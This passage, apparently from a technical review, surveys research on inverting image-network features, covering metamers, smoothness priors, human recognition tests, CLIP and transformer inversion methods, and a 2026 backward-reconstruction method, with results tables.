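One modified version of AlexNet smooths the features before each subsampling step. Another starts with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and adds noise during training. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised far more metamers from the network with smoothing. Smoothing helped most at intermediate layers and made little difference at the last ones. This fits the suggestion that subsampling causes some of the fine patterns in inversions, but subsampling can't explain the failure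 at the deepest layers.

### The 2014 prior in a recognition test

Feather and colleagues also tested whether a smoothness prior would solve the problem. They made new metamers of the standard AlexNet with a close copy of the 2014 objective, including its stronger smoothing for deeper layers. They tried two step sizes because the usual one gave rather grey images.

The 20 participants recognised these images better than metamers made without a prior, but less well than metamers from an adversarially trained AlexNet, which were also made without one. Recognition was far below the level for natural photographs. This is better evidence than the 13-person preference study of 2016 because participants had to identify the object.

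The smoothness prior also made the codes harder to match. At its strongest setting, only 2 of 400 images from the first ReLU layer passed the checks. For an ordinary AlexNet, smoothness helps people recognise an inversion but doesn't make up for how the network was trained. The test didn't include stronger priors such as an untrained network or a trained decoder.

### What an unrecognisable match can prove

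Feather and colleagues interpret unrecognisable metamers as a sign of invariances that the network has and people lack, and say that many of these invariances are specific to a single network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers of various image networks, other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people did.

Each person might also have invariances that other people don't share, in which case the result would not be evidence of a difference between people and networks. Nobody can test this directly, because making a person's metamers would require detailed measurements of that person's brain activity. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and architecture greatly reduced the invariances specific to each of their networks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them.

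The strange images may instead be artefacts of the search. Any image that matches a code is a real example of an invariance, but one search may not find a typical match. Starting from white noise, gradient descent may reach a noisy match long before it gets near a natural one. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search doesn't sample all metamers evenly, but they argue that this couldn't explain the overall gap between people and networks.

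Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, measured how much the search matters. They inverted penultimate-layer codes with the same feature loss and changed only the prior. The first version had no prior. The second combined smoothness-related priors with a search over waves and small random transformations. The third rewarded images for looking different from the target, as scored by LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity.

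The score is the share of inversions that look more like the target than like the starting noise. People judged only the images made without a prior, and LPIPS scored all three versions. The table gives the results for ImageNet networks.

| Network | People, no prior | LPIPS, no prior | LPIPS, image priors | LPIPS, reward for difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, standard | 0% | 0% | 17.0% | 0% |
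| ResNet50, standard | 5.3% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| VGG16, standard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet18, robust | 93.2% | 42.0% | 46.8% | 0.3% |
| ResNet50, robust | 99.5% | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| VGG16, robust | 95.5% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 11.0% |

People nearly always judged the inversion closer to the noise than to the photograph for standard networks, and closer to the photograph for robust ones. In a harder task, they matched each inversion to one of three photographs, where guessing would give 33%. They scored 38% for the standard ResNet50 and 99.5% for the robust one. Even when the three photographs were similar, they scored 97% for the robust network.

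These scores are much higher than the incomplete recognition that Feather and colleagues reported, but the tasks differ. A participant who can see the original needs only a rough resemblance to make the match, which is less than they would need to name an image after a brief glimpse.

The last column shows that robust networks also have matches that look unlike the target. Plain gradient descent doesn't usually reach them, so its recognisable images partly depend on the path the search takes. But no people judged the images in this column, and a search that lowers an LPIPS score might do so partly by exploiting weaknesses in LPIPS, not only by changing how the picture looks. LPIPS also gave the robust networks much worse results than people did, so its exact percentages mean little.

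Nanda and colleagues conclude that comparisons between networks should not use image priors, because priors make a network's invariances appear more human than they are. They also note that these priors work poorly when the target is noisy, because they remove fine detail that belongs in the reconstruction. Their result also suggests that when reconstruction without a prior fails, the code may still contain the photograph's content.

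### Other searches from 2025

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) introduced a search for invariances that doesn't use the network's gradients. It reports that its images from late layers of standard networks were much easier for other networks to recognise than ordinary metamers were. The images were also further from the original photographs on average, so smaller changes don't explain why they were easier to recognise. The same networks therefore have both recognisable and unrecognisable late-layer invariances, and the search method affects which kind it finds. The comparison did not test recognition by people.

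Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, kept gradient descent but matched each image to the codes of several networks, taking ten steps with one network before moving on to the next, for 40,000 steps in total. They chose layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. At 80%, metamers of VGG19 alone were unrecognisable, while those matched to AlexNet, two ResNets and ConvNeXt together were recognisable, at least according to other networks and automatic measures of image quality.

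The beak example shows why this can work. Suppose a second network has the same features, except that its response to the fine pattern has the opposite sign. For a left beak, the codes then require

L + R = 1, L − R + 10t = 1 and L − R − 10t = 1.

The only solution is L = 1, R = 0 and t = 0. A pattern that fools one network worsens the match with the other, so the search has to reconstruct the beak accurately. This supports Feather and colleagues' claim that some invariances are specific to one network. It is weaker evidence about any single code, because four codes together constrain the image more than one does.

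The ensemble method worked better for some architectures than others. Ordinary vision transformers gave unrecognisable late-layer metamers even in a group of four. Adversarially trained ones gave natural-looking images, but other networks often failed to recognise them.

The evidence therefore suggests that the invariances are real, but that the search affects which of them appear. None of these experiments directly measured whether parts were in the right positions, so they do not show how much layout AlexNet's fully connected layers retain.

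### Predicting a unit's response

People may recognise a synthetic image yet learn little from it about how a unit responds to real photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this for channels of GoogLeNet. The study used activation maximisation rather than inversion, with the search over waves that Olah and colleagues introduced in 2017.

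Participants saw reference images, either synthetic or photographic, that strongly or weakly activated a channel. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the channel more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Reference images | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
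| One strong, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

The first experiment had 10 participants and the second 23. The synthetic images clearly helped, since people without any reference images scored close to 50%. But photographs helped more, and people using them were more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than other participants. Choosing channels with especially clear synthetic images made no significant difference either.

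One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how a network responds to natural inputs. The test was easier than most practical uses because the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's response.

Synthetic images may help separate what activates a unit from things that merely occur alongside it. A photograph of a dog's face can't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this possible advantage using photographs that strongly activated a channel. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought would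 activate the channel more.

The experiment had five groups of 50 participants. One group had no reference images and scored 60%. The other four saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. They scored between 66% and 68%, with no significant differences among them. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would score about 63%.

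The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain the low scores. Results varied more between channels than between types of reference image. People did well on a few channels, but were near chance on many and clearly below it on one. Zimmermann and colleagues note that a square of fixed size often can't cover exactly the part of a photograph that drives a channel, so more precise changes to the photographs might still reveal an advantage for synthetic images.

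## 2021 to 2026: simple priors on transformers, CLIP and newer encoders

From 2021, researchers applied hand-made priors to vision transformers and CLIP, but a smoothness weight that suited one network often failed on another. Randomly changing the image and searching from coarse to fine made the weight less important and produced recognisable pictures without a trained generator. Most of these pictures were made to match a class or a sentence rather than a photograph's features. In 2026, Shu argued that looking for a better prior was the wrong approach.

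### Patches, attention and image codes that match text

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/32, a common version, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide. It multiplies the 3,072 colour values of each patch by learned weights to get 768 numbers, then adds a code for the patch's position. A fiftieth token, the class token, does not correspond to any patch and collects information used to predict the label.

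The tokens then pass through a series of attention layers. Each layer updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, using weights that depend on their content. There is no pooling, so the grid stays 7 × 7 throughout. In AlexNet, features depend on larger areas of the image in deeper layers, and the grid disappears at fc6. In a transformer, a token can contain information from the whole image after one attention layer but still keeps its place in the grid.

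The first step in ViT-B/32 reduces each patch from 3,072 values to 768, so at least 2,304 independent changes to the patch, three quarters of the total, have no effect on any feature. The prior alone determines the image in those directions. ViT-B/16 has patches 16 pixels wide, with 768 colour values each, so its first step need not lose anything. Random shifts help with the larger patches, because a pattern that doesn't affect the tokens at one alignment usually does once the image has moved by a few pixels.

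CLIP consists of an image encoder, which may be a transformer or a convolutional network, and a text encoder. The two encoders produce codes of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image's code and its caption's code, and lowers the similarity between the image's code and those of the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity is 1 when two codes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

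*Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024), which used a diffusion model as the prior, found CLIP's image encoder much easier to invert than a classifier at the same depth. One might expect CLIP's codes to be hard to invert, because the captions it learns from usually say what is in a picture but seldom exactly where. The paper suggests that CLIP keeps more of the image because its codes have to serve many tasks.

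### Why a smoothness weight doesn't carry over

If one network's feature loss has pixel gradients ten times as large as another's, the same weight λ on the prior smooths the image only a tenth as strongly relative to the loss. Mahendran and Vedaldi divided the feature loss by the size of the target code, which puts losses from different networks on the same scale, but their pixel gradients can still differ in size.

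Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, report that the best regularization weights "vary wildly" with the architecture and the training data. For example, when they generate an image of a cash machine from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a small weight on total variation makes the image noisy and a large one makes it blurred.

Weights from different papers are also hard to compare because the formulas differ. Ghiasi and colleagues define total variation for each direction of shift as

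(Σ (shifted pixel − pixel)²)^{1/2},

with the square root outside the sum over the image. If brightness along a row rises by 12 levels in a single step, this penalty is 12. If it rises in twelve equal steps, the penalty is √12, or about 3.5. True total variation is 12 in both cases. This version therefore favours gradual slopes, as the quadratic penalty does, although it has the name of a penalty that allows sharp edges.

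### Random colours in place of a tuned penalty

Plug-In Inversion generates class images, so it is a form of activation maximisation. It maximises the log-probability of a class without an explicit penalty, and randomly changes the image at each step. The idea is that the network should still classify a picture of a bird as a bird after the change.

The most important change is ColorShift, which transforms each colour channel by

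x → σx − μ.

The program draws μ between −1 and 1, and σ between about 0.37 and 2.72, so a channel's contrast can fall to about a third or nearly triple. It averages the loss over up to 32 differently coloured copies. With ColorShift, the cash machine looked much the same at every smoothness weight, including zero. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that unnatural colours force the search to find meaningful shapes, because natural colours and textures alone can no longer produce a high score.

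Two further rules, enlarging and padding, control the layout. The search starts with a 28 × 28 pixel patch of noise for a final image of 224 × 224. At each of seven stages, the program enlarges the patch, adds a border of fresh noise and runs another 400 steps. The first stage enlarges the patch to 42 pixels and pads it to 56. Enlarging sets the broad structure before the details. Growing the image outwards from the centre keeps the main features from scattering to the edges, a tendency that Ghiasi and colleagues attribute to the network's invariance to shifts.

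These rules affect layout, unlike blurring or a smoothness penalty, but they favour a main object in the middle of the picture regardless of what the network has learned. A well-placed volcano is therefore little evidence that the network's features determine where a volcano belongs. In an inversion, the same rules could move a bird from the edge of the photograph towards the centre.

Ghiasi and colleagues chose the settings on one ResNet-50 and used them unchanged on dozens of networks, including transformers and MLPs that mix information between patches without attention. They compared the method with a search that used L2 and total-variation penalties, and used a range of other networks to label the resulting images. The Inception score in the table is higher when a classifier assigns confident and varied labels to the images.

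| Network inverted | Method | Correct label | Correct label in top five | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 89.5% | 28.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | L2 and total variation | 35.2% | 49.6% | 2.7 |
| ResMLP-36 | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 62.0% | 6.8 |
| ResMLP-36 | L2 and total variation | 51.3% | 61.3% | 3.3 |

The improvement was large on the transformer, but on the MLP the two methods produced recognisable classes about equally well. The fixed settings therefore save tuning but do not always give better images.

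The images also have strange colours because nothing in the method favours natural ones. DeepInversion, which adds penalties based on stored feature statistics, gave more natural colours and textures but sometimes confusing content. Starting DeepInversion from a finished Plug-In image largely preserved the layout and improved the colours. DeepInversion needs statistics from batch normalisation layers, which vision transformers don't have.

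### Inverting a sentence with CLIP

CLIP allows a search for an image that matches any sentence. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, start from noise and maximise

cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − a·TV(x) − b·‖x‖₁.

V and T are the image and text encoders, p is the sentence, and A is a random change to the image. The last term penalises the sum of the absolute pixel values, and a and b are the weights of the two penalties. The method still uses total variation, but combines it with random changes much stronger than the small shifts of 2016. At every step the program rotates the image by up to 30 degrees, moves it by up to 10% of its width, rescales it to between 70% and 120%, and alters its colours. Half the time it also adds noise. The search takes 3,400 steps. The image starts at 64 × 64 pixels and is enlarged to 128 × 128 after 900 steps and to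 224 × 224 after 1,800.

The results are much more coherent than the class images of 2013. The prompt "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" gave a picture containing all of these, and celebrities' names gave recognisable faces. Kazemi and colleagues also compared three CLIP models with ResNet50 image encoders. The one trained on 400 million image–caption pairs gave better images than those trained on 12 and 15 million. They think this is because it had more training data, though the three datasets also differ in content.

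The search includes the right concepts in a picture more reliably than it arranges them correctly. For "A big dog chasing a small kitten", it produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. Earlier tests had found that shuffling the words of a sentence hardly changes CLIP's score for how well the sentence fits an image. No image prior could correct this mistake, because CLIP's encoding of the text barely distinguishes the two scenes.

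Kazemi and colleagues also used the images to look for bias. Another CLIP model classified 98 of 100 images for "A successful student in university" as showing a man, and all 100 images for a nurse as showing a woman. When the prompt specified a gender, its classification matched more than 99% of the time. These percentages show the direction of a bias better than its strength. The search looks for the best match, so nearly every run can end with a man even if pictures of men fit the student prompt only slightly better. The classifier may also have learned some of the same associations from similar data.

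The search sometimes produced sexual images from harmless prompts, including "A beautiful landscape". The words closest to that prompt's code were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to the resulting image's code included slurs and sexual terms, so the two codes evidently still differed in important ways. Kazemi and colleagues see such images as a sign of poorly filtered training data, but they caution that behaviour found by generating images may not appear when CLIP is used in other ways.

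All these experiments use a sentence as the target, and many different pictures can fit the same sentence. The experiments therefore show what CLIP associates with words, but not how much of a particular photograph its image embeddings preserve.

### Several resolutions at once

Ghiasi and Kazemi's methods work through the resolutions in order. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimise several resolutions at the same time. The image is a sum,

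x = x₀ + U₁(p₁) + U₂(p₂) + … + U_n(p_n),

where x₀ is a starting image, each p is a small or large picture that the program can change, and each U enlarges its picture to full size. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), which uses the same method, sets the smallest component at 8 × 8 pixels. It also shifts the summed image at random and crops it.

For example, a row of four pixels can be written as the sum of four single-pixel values, two values that each cover a pair of pixels, and one value that covers the whole row. Each value's gradient is the sum of the gradients of the pixels it covers. The table shows how far a pixel moves in one plain gradient step of size η when every pixel's gradient is 1 or −1.

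| Pixel gradients | Ordinary search | Three resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | η | 7η |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | η | 3η |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | η | η |

The uniform change moves each pixel by η through its own value, 2η through the pair's value and 4η through the row's value. In the alternating pattern, the gradients cancel in the pair and row values, so each pixel moves by only η. Broad shapes therefore form several times as fast as fine stripes. Like the search over waves, this slows fine patterns without ruling them out, but each coarse value affects only one part of the picture, unlike a wave. The coarse values also stay adjustable to the end, whereas a search that works through the resolutions in order mostly adds detail to the structure found at earlier resolutions.

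Fort and Whitaker generated pictures in a wide range of subjects and styles this way. Earlier experiments with CLIP had usually searched over the inputs of a trained generator, which supplied much of the realism. Here, all knowledge of what things look like comes from the network under study, so the pictures are good evidence that networks trained to recognise images contain much more visual information than the 2014 inversions recovered. But the generated pictures have no originals to compare them with, so they can't show whether the method would recover the positions of objects in a given photograph.

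*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* adopted the method because unconstrained searches over pixels tend to exploit the quirks of one model and produce images that other models mostly fail to recognize.

### Total variation in 2026

Total variation remains a standard tool for looking at new encoders. Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026), in *Hypersolid*, trained a ResNet-50 without labels, using a rule that pushes image codes apart only when they are nearly the same. To see what the codes retain, they inverted them by minimising

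1 − cos(f(x), f(x₀)) + 2 × TV(x),

where f(x₀) is the code of a real photograph. This is feature inversion in the original sense, with an actual image code as the target. The cosine ignores the length of the code and compares only its direction.

Their penalty sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is true total variation with β = 1, unlike the penalty in most of the 2014 inversions. As written, the sum runs over the whole image, so average differences of only 0.01 would add up to about 1,000 per colour channel, while the cosine term is at most 2. The program presumably averages over pixels instead, which is another reason not to compare weights between papers.

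The search goes through five image sizes, from 28 to 224 pixels, with 4,000 steps at each. The program shifts the image at random by up to 32 pixels and applies a slight blur every 50 steps. The blur may matter more than it seems, because it counteracts the isolated spikes that true total variation can leave. Each blur reduces a single-pixel spike to about 62% of its height, and the program applies 80 of them at each size.

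Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo compared the results with inversions of a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The DINO images looked more realistic but resembled collages, with repeated cats and a boat in the sky. The Hypersolid images were more like paintings, with a single boat on the sea, though its shape had changed considerably and it had a red funnel that was not in the photograph.

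A simple prior makes the funnel easier to interpret. A diffusion decoder might have added one because boats in its training data often have them, but total variation contains no information about boats, so the funnel must come from the network or from an accident of the search. The smoothness penalty alone also can't explain why one set of images has more repetition, because the two networks have the same architecture and went through the same kind of inversion.

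The comparison can't establish much beyond that. It covers only a handful of photographs and reports neither feature-space errors nor results from repeated starts, so some of the differences could be due to how well each search went. Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo suggest that Hypersolid gives many related images nearly the same code, while DINO's codes are more varied, but they say this needs further analysis. In their tests, a simple classifier trained on the codes was right 64.4% of the time with DINO and 55.6% with Hypersolid, which fits the suggestion. But a measure of how many independent directions the codes occupy was slightly higher for Hypersolid (1,013) than for DINO (933).

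### The same features, three different images

Shu ran the ordinary search on 16 photographs, using the last grid of features in ResNet18. The search used a total-variation weight of 0.1, a small L2 penalty and shifts of up to four pixels, and ran for 2,000 steps from each of three random starts. The reconstructions' features had an average cosine similarity of 0.958 with the target. However, their pixels had a cosine similarity of only 0.035 with the original photographs, about the same as two unrelated photographs. Reconstructions from different starts had a similarity of 0.101 with one another.

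This is a clear example of many images fitting one code, and it occurs at a layer that still has a 7 × 7 grid. It is less clear that the photographs were unrecoverable. Pixel similarity can be low when the outlines are right but the brightness is wrong, and the baseline was fairly weak by current standards, with no coarse-to-fine stage or strong random changes.

Shu concludes that the missing ingredient is "the local computation that produced the selected feature", not another prior, penalty or decoder. When a photograph passes through the network, it determines which ReLUs are active and how strongly each feature responds to small changes in the previous layer. Shu's method calculates these derivatives for the original photograph, while an ordinary search calculates them for the image it is building.

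### Working backwards without a search

Backpropagation follows the right connections back to the image, but it returns a gradient rather than an estimate of the earlier layer's values. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by 10, an input of 2 produces an output of 20. Sending 20 back through the layer gives 10 × 20 = 200, which must be multiplied by a correction factor of 1/100 to recover the input.

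For a real layer, Shu estimates the correction from 4,096 photographs. If H is the true value at the earlier layer and R is the signal that backpropagation returns, the correction is

G = S_HR (S_RR + λI)⁻¹.

S_HR is the average product of H and R over the photographs, S_RR is the average product of R with itself, and λI keeps the calculation stable. This is a Wiener filter, which, apart from the small effect of λ, gives the linear estimate with the lowest squared error. For images, the filter has one matrix per spatial frequency, and each matrix mixes all the channels.

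One correction can't suit every photograph because the derivatives change with the image, so a second stage checks and adjusts the estimate. If the shared factor in the example is 1/80, the first estimate is 2.5. Passing this forward gives 25, which is 5 too high. Passing the error of −5 back gives −50, and a second fitted factor of 1/100 turns this into a correction of −0.5, so the final estimate is 2. The program repeats both stages from the chosen layer down to the pixels. After calibration, reconstructing an image takes about 0.14 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for the search, but the stored matrices for ResNet50 take up 25 gigabytes.

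The table gives the average pixel similarity to the original for 1,024 new photographs in ResNet50.

| Features inverted | Pixel similarity |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 of 17 | 0.945 |
| Stage 5 | 0.928 |
| Stage 9 | 0.934 |
| Stage 17, the last 7 × 7 grid | 0.933 |
| Eight channels of the last grid | 0.893 |
| One channel of the last grid, four examples | 0.825, 0.598, 0.924, 0.920 |

The same kind of method reached 0.702 on ViT-B/32 and 0.504 on Swin-T, a transformer that merges patches in stages. For CLIP's last features, it reached 0.910 with a ResNet50 encoder and 0.752 with ViT-B/16.

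### Whether this still counts as inversion

The obvious objection to Shu's method is that it uses derivatives taken from the original photograph, so its reconstructions can hardly fail to resemble it. The single-channel results support this objection strongly. One channel of the last grid has 49 numbers and the image has 150,528, yet two of the four channels gave a similarity of 0.92. Since 49 numbers can't hold that much detail, most of it must come from the derivatives. This would also explain why the similarity hardly falls with depth, whereas inversions from the code alone get steadily worse.

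Shu combined one photograph's features with another's derivatives to test where the information came from. The last two columns of the table show how similar the result is to each photograph.

| Network | Both from one photograph | Swapped: similarity to source of derivatives | Swapped: similarity to source of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.023 |
| Swin-T | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.031 |
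| ViT-B/32 | 0.692 | 0.100 | 0.249 |

In ResNet18, the result looks almost entirely like the photograph that supplied the derivatives. In ViT-B/32, the features have more influence, but the result only weakly resembles either photograph.

DeconvNet has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it reuses the original image's pooling switches. The derivatives contain those switches and the state of every ReLU, so Mahendran and Vedaldi's criticism that DeconvNet copies the geometry also applies here.

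Shu replies that the photograph is never added to the output directly. If the chosen features are all zero, the output is exactly zero, and different channels give different pictures. These checks rule out a fixed template but not copying, because a method that multiplied the original photograph by a single number from the features would also return zero for zero features.

The outputs are often not pre-images either. When Shu ran them back through the network, their features had a similarity to the target of 0.65 for ResNet18 and 0.25 for ViT-B/32, compared with 0.958 for the ordinary search on ResNet18. For EfficientNet-B0's averaged features and class scores, the similarity was zero or slightly negative.

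Shu accepts much of this, saying that the method is not meant to reconstruct an image from a compressed code and should not be judged correct or incorrect by how closely its output resembles the photograph. Shu also says that the comparison with the ordinary search is not a strict contest, because the two procedures have different information. On those terms, the 0.93 figure does not measure what ResNet50's features retain.

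The claim about priors is harder to defend for the original question. Someone who has only the code doesn't have the derivatives of the unknown photograph, so a prior is the only way to choose among the matching images. A better prior can substantially improve the reconstruction. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder, for example, recovered the colour of an apple from AlexNet's class scores.

Shu's method is more useful for finding which parts of a known photograph a feature relates to. In ViT-B/32, Shu inverted the 49 patch tokens one at a time for 128 photographs and measured how much of each result lay in the token's own patch. The share was 41.7% at stage 2, 13.9% at stage 8 and 6.5% at stage 14, the last. An even spread over the image would give 2.0%. Tokens become much less local with depth, even though the token grid stays the same size. Setting any one patch token to zero at the last stage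 had no effect on the label, because the classifier uses only the class token.
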